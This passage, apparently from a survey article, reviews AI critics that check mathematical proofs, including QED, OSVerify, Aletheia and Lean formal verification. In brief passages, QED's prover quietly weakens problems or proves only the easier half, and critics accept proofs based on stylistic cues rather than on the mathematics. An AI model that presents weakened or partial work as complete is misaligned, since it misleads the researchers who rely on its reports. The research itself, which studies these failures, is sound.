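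Transfer within a subject looks better. Zhang and colleagues trained critics on school mathematics, and using one to choose among 32 drafts raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 28% to 44.6%. CriticGPT, which trained mainly on code, also found faults in other kinds of answers. OpenAI ran it on ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless", and had people review the answers in which it reported a problem. The reviewers agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second annotator gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the "flawless" answers. CriticGPT was therefore good at picking out answers worth a second look, but most of its reports didn't lead to a substantially lower rating.

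## Critics of mathematical proofs

Most of the critics described so far judged answers that an experimenter could compare with a known result. A proof of an open problem has no known solution to compare it with, so someone has to read the argument to check it. DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs did well under expert grading, but they were for contest problems that people had already solved.

A single gap can invalidate a proof and still be hard to see. Hard2Verify, a set of 200 model-written competition proofs, includes a solution about a rectangle cut into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution relies on the false claim that every cut runs straight across the whole rectangle. The claim fails when a square is cut in half horizontally and then only its lower half is cut vertically. Yet expert annotators had marked every step correct. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited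 Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) rechecked the set and moved five of the 42 solutions labelled valid to the invalid group, four of them because of a false step.

False lemmas do more damage when a system builds on them. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes Danus, a system he helped build, in which several agents prove small facts and add them to a shared graph once a critic accepts them. *Turing Agent* (2026) distinguishes this kind of acceptance by a language model from formal proof checking. In one Danus run, the graph grew to 3,157 facts, and the final theorem depended on 499 of them. If each of those 499 independently had a one in 1,000 chance of being false, all of them would be true only 61% of the time. Liu reports that Danus's critic occasionally accepted false statements, and that such errors can ruin a run.

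### Aletheia

Google DeepMind's Aletheia is a research agent built on Gemini Deep Think, a reasoning model. It runs a revision loop with three roles, which *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) calls generator, verifier and reviser. The verifier judges a proof in ordinary mathematical prose, not in a formal language. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), Aletheia can also search the web to confirm that a theorem exists and use outside tools to check complicated expressions.

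In February 2026, eleven mathematicians released First Proof, a set of ten lemmas from their own current research. A majority of expert assessors accepted Aletheia's solutions to six of them. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) collected ten proofs that two versions of Aletheia had written for those six problems. Experts had certified nine as sound, and the tenth (7A) was flawed. Neither result shows how often Aletheia's proofs are correct, because the first counts problems solved and the second comes from proofs that Sun chose to test critics.

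Aletheia also worked through 700 conjectures that a database of Paul Erdős's problems listed as open, and solved four open ones autonomously. The study also reports a figure of 13 out of 700. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) explains that the 13 include cases where the system found an existing solution in the literature, and that nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 problems were open. Neither figure measures how often the critic accepted a wrong proof.

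### QED and its 17 accepted proofs

*QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name that writes and checks proofs. Its verifiers see the problem and the finished proof, but not the prover's reasoning or earlier attempts. To test the system, seven experts or groups of experts contributed 18 research projects, with problems for which they knew of no complete solution. QED solved five of the projects.

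The verifiers first compare the claim in the proof with the original problem, word by word, because models sometimes made a problem easier by adding an assumption or proving only a special case. They then look up each cited theorem and check that its conditions hold. They read a proof step by step only if it passes these checks. The prover also has to mark its hardest original steps and write them out in full. Without this rule, it proved the easier half of two probability results and only sketched the harder half.

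GPT-5.5 wrote 214 candidate proofs, and verifiers running the same model accepted 17. Experts upheld all 17. An earlier version of the system also used one model in separate calls, but it accepted flawed proofs more often. The staged checks may have reduced these errors, although the model may have improved too.

Zero errors in 17 is still a small sample. If a share q of accepted proofs were false, and each proof were an independent draw, the chance of seeing 17 correct ones in a row would be (1 − q)¹⁷. Setting this chance to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

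q = 1 − 0.05^(1/17) ≈ 0.16

So the result is compatible with up to about 16% of accepted proofs being false. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the proofs weren't independent. An and colleagues list 13 successful runs for QED's more elaborate mode, and ten of them belong to a single project on fluid equations. If the 17 proofs carried only as much information as eight independent ones, the limit would rise to 31%.

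Much less is known about the 197 rejected proofs, since An and colleagues report no expert review of them. The false rejection rate could be high. If just 17 of the rejected proofs were valid, the critic would have rejected half of the valid proofs it saw. A false rejection wasted only time and money when the prover later produced another valid proof of the same problem. In the unsolved projects, it could have meant missing a discovery, though several of these were on famous problems, where a valid proof was unlikely.

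### One-sided verification

Nie and colleagues limit false rejections because a critic can avoid false acceptances by rejecting nearly everything. In what they call one-sided verification, the critic should reject as many invalid proofs as possible while keeping the false rejection rate below a limit such as 5%. This suits research, where valid proofs are rare and experts have little time to read invalid ones. To find one valid proof, an expert must read an average of 1/p accepted proofs, where p is the critic's precision. If 5% of candidates are valid and the false rejection rate is 5%, the expert reads about 14 accepted proofs for each valid one when the critic rejects 36% of invalid proofs, and about nine when it rejects 58%.

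Their method, OSVerify, separates finding an error from confirming it:

1. Propose: a model splits the proof in two and then splits the halves again. It looks for errors in the whole proof and in each part, always with the full text in view.
2. Validate: in a separate call, the model receives one alleged error and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the proof. It does this 16 times for each alleged error.
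3. Decide: the system rejects the proof if any single alleged error gets enough "serious" votes.

The search produces a long list of suspected errors, and the validation step checks them so that false ones don't cause valid proofs to be rejected. This step has to be accurate, because one false alarm is enough to reject a valid proof, just as one falsely reported clash was enough to reject a correct graph colouring.

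The table shows the share of invalid proofs that each method rejected when false rejections were limited to 5%. Putnam100 contains undergraduate contest problems, and FirstProof-Eval contains solutions to 20 First Proof problems from two releases. Nie and colleagues used a fairly weak model, gpt-oss-120b, as the critic to imitate the situation where research problems are beyond a critic's own ability.

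| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole proof | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 judgements | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single judgement rejected too many valid proofs, so the only way to stay within the limit was to accept every proof.

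The Putnam results may be too optimistic. All the valid solutions were official ones and models wrote all the invalid ones, so a critic could do well by recognising who wrote a proof. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) found similar clues in another set of proofs, where a rule that checked only for the word "triangle" and a row of dashes was right 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1. The rule worked because models often got geometry wrong, and the models with the most correct proofs happened to separate sections with dashes. OSVerify's validator was trained partly on other Putnam solutions, and the training helped far more on Putnam100 than on FirstProof-Eval, as we would expect if the validator had learned some of these clues.

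Nie and colleagues also chose the rejection thresholds in the table using the test proofs themselves, which a real user couldn't do. They therefore ran a second test on Putnam100, with thresholds based on 100 other valid solutions. OSVerify without the trained validator rejected 45 of 58 invalid proofs and 2 of 50 valid ones. Voting rejected no proofs, because the threshold needed to protect valid proofs was higher than any score voting could give.

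### Eleven preprints from OpenAI

Nie and colleagues then used OSVerify with stronger models to review 11 OpenAI preprints, each claiming to solve a central problem in its field. They report that it found nontrivial errors in all 11, which OpenAI's internal models had missed and human experts confirmed. The papers' main conclusions survived revision. The account of the review doesn't give the total number of errors that OSVerify alleged, so its false alarm rate on these papers is unknown.

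The share of a critic's alleged errors that are real, called its precision, can vary widely. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), a checker based on GPT-5 looked for objective errors in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas and calculations. Experts examined 316 of the alleged errors and confirmed 263, or 83%. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, an earlier benchmark of errors in scientific papers, no model had a precision above 6.1% or found more than 21.1% of the errors. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the results show why the number of alleged errors is of little use unless we also know how many were confirmed.

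OSVerify also found an error in a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory, after 12 rounds of review by other AI systems had found nothing. This is a reason not to treat a clean review as evidence of correctness. But Liu, who describes the case, is an author of both OSVerify and the proof, and a few successes chosen by the developers can't show how often the system misses an error.

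### Smaller steps, more votes or a larger critic

Sun tried to make a critic stricter by having it write out the missing details of every step. For each step, the critic lists what the argument uses from earlier in the proof and from outside it, and supplies a proof or a source for each outside result. It marks a step as flawed only if it can point to a definite error, which it then checks again. The system accepts a proof once every step passes, and rejects it if the critic confirms a flaw or stops making progress.

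The test used 21 First Proof solutions, and the table gives averages over three runs. GPT-5.4 and Codex 5.4 were the underlying models.

| Method | Invalid proofs rejected, of 10 | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, one prompt | 7.67 | 8.33 |
| Codex, one strict prompt | 8 | 7.33 |
| Codex, one sentence at a time | 9 | 9 |
| Codex, full step-level method | 10 | 8 |

The full method was the only one to reject Aletheia's flawed proof 7A. But it got 18 of 21 verdicts right, the same as reading one sentence at a time, because it caught one more invalid proof and wrongly rejected one more valid one. It rejected all ten invalid proofs, which by the calculation used for QED is compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to 26%.

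The valid proofs it rejected depended on conventions that specialists don't write down. In one problem, the critic objected that some entries of a matrix could be zero, which would make a later division impossible. The stated definition allowed zeros, but experts assume the entries are positive. Sun also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when prompted once to find flaws or gaps. He suspects that the model had seen First Proof material in training, which would make the benchmark a poor test of newer critics.

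Mahdavi and colleagues had less success with a critic that judged each step separately and accepted a proof only if every step passed. This approach raised precision but made the critic reject many more correct proofs, and overall accuracy fell. The methods of Sun and of Nie and colleagues each include a second check meant to limit this problem.

Repeated votes help up to a point. When Mahdavi and colleagues used a critic to choose the best of several proofs, its choices improved up to about 32 judgements per proof, then levelled off. Nie and colleagues found that going from 16 to 64 votes didn't increase the share of invalid proofs rejected on Putnam100 or FirstProof-Eval at the 5% limit. As with repeated sampling of short answers, more votes can't remove a mistake the critic makes consistently.

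More votes also take a lot of compute, so Mahdavi and colleagues used them only on the best candidates. Their system generated 256 proofs of a problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, narrowed them to 16 in a knockout tournament, and judged each of those 32 times. That takes about 750 calls, compared with 8,192 for judging all 256 proofs 32 times. The system selected a correct proof half the time, while a tournament alone never did.

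Larger critics are generally more accurate. On a set of 292 proofs, Qwen3 models with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters judged 64%, 74% and 82% of the proofs correctly, compared with an estimated 90% for human graders. But a tiny classifier that couldn't follow a proof reached 75% on the same set, so these scores may partly reflect the style of the proofs.

Reinforcement learning had a similarly ambiguous effect on the 30-billion-parameter model. On 204 competition proofs, training raised its precision from 23% to 54%. With a stricter prompt and no training, precision reached 58%, but the model rejected more correct proofs. On problems with a numerical answer, where style gave fewer clues to correctness, training raised precision only from 60% to 63%. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to spot missing justifications rather than to check the mathematics.

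Even a critic much stronger than the generator can fail on hard problems. Mahdavi and colleagues asked GPT-5 to judge 48 proofs that the weaker gpt-oss-120b had written for two hard olympiad problems. All 48 were wrong, so although GPT-5 accepted only seven (a false acceptance rate of 15%), every proof it accepted was wrong. Neither a majority vote over five judgements nor access to a correct solution fixed this.

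### What Lean settles

With a formal proof checker, an unproved lemma can't pass just because it sounds plausible. In Lean, the checker used most often in this work, an author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. If the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the stated definitions and axioms, however long the argument is and whether a person or a model wrote it.

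Formalising research takes work, and Lean's library doesn't yet cover many advanced concepts, so much new mathematics still depends on reviewers. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 model-written manuscripts, about half of them unverified. According to Liu, three were withdrawn within days because of a sign error, and another fourteen needed revision.

Lean also can't determine whether the formal theorem matches what its author meant. For example, subtraction of natural numbers in Lean stops at zero, so 2 − 5 equals 0. If the person translating a conjecture about the difference between two quantities overlooks this, the formal version can be much easier to prove, or false. Lean's kernel will still accept a correct proof of the altered statement.

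Sometimes the original statement is itself unclear. Erdős Problem #728 was the first of Erdős's problems to be regarded as solved by an AI system on its own, with no earlier solution in the literature, and the proof was in Lean. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that the wording on the problem's website had been vague and that Erdős's intention was uncertain. Lean could check a proof of one interpretation, but people had to decide which one he had meant.

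The same issue arose with a much larger proof in September 2026. OpenAI announced that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and supplied about 230,000 lines of Lean code. Liu reports a dispute over whether the formal statement captures the informal one. Checking the proof again can't resolve this dispute, so a critic, human or model, has to compare the formal theorem with the intended one, much as QED's verifiers compare a proof's claim with the original problem. The theorem is far shorter than 230,000 lines, but the critic also has to check every definition the theorem uses.
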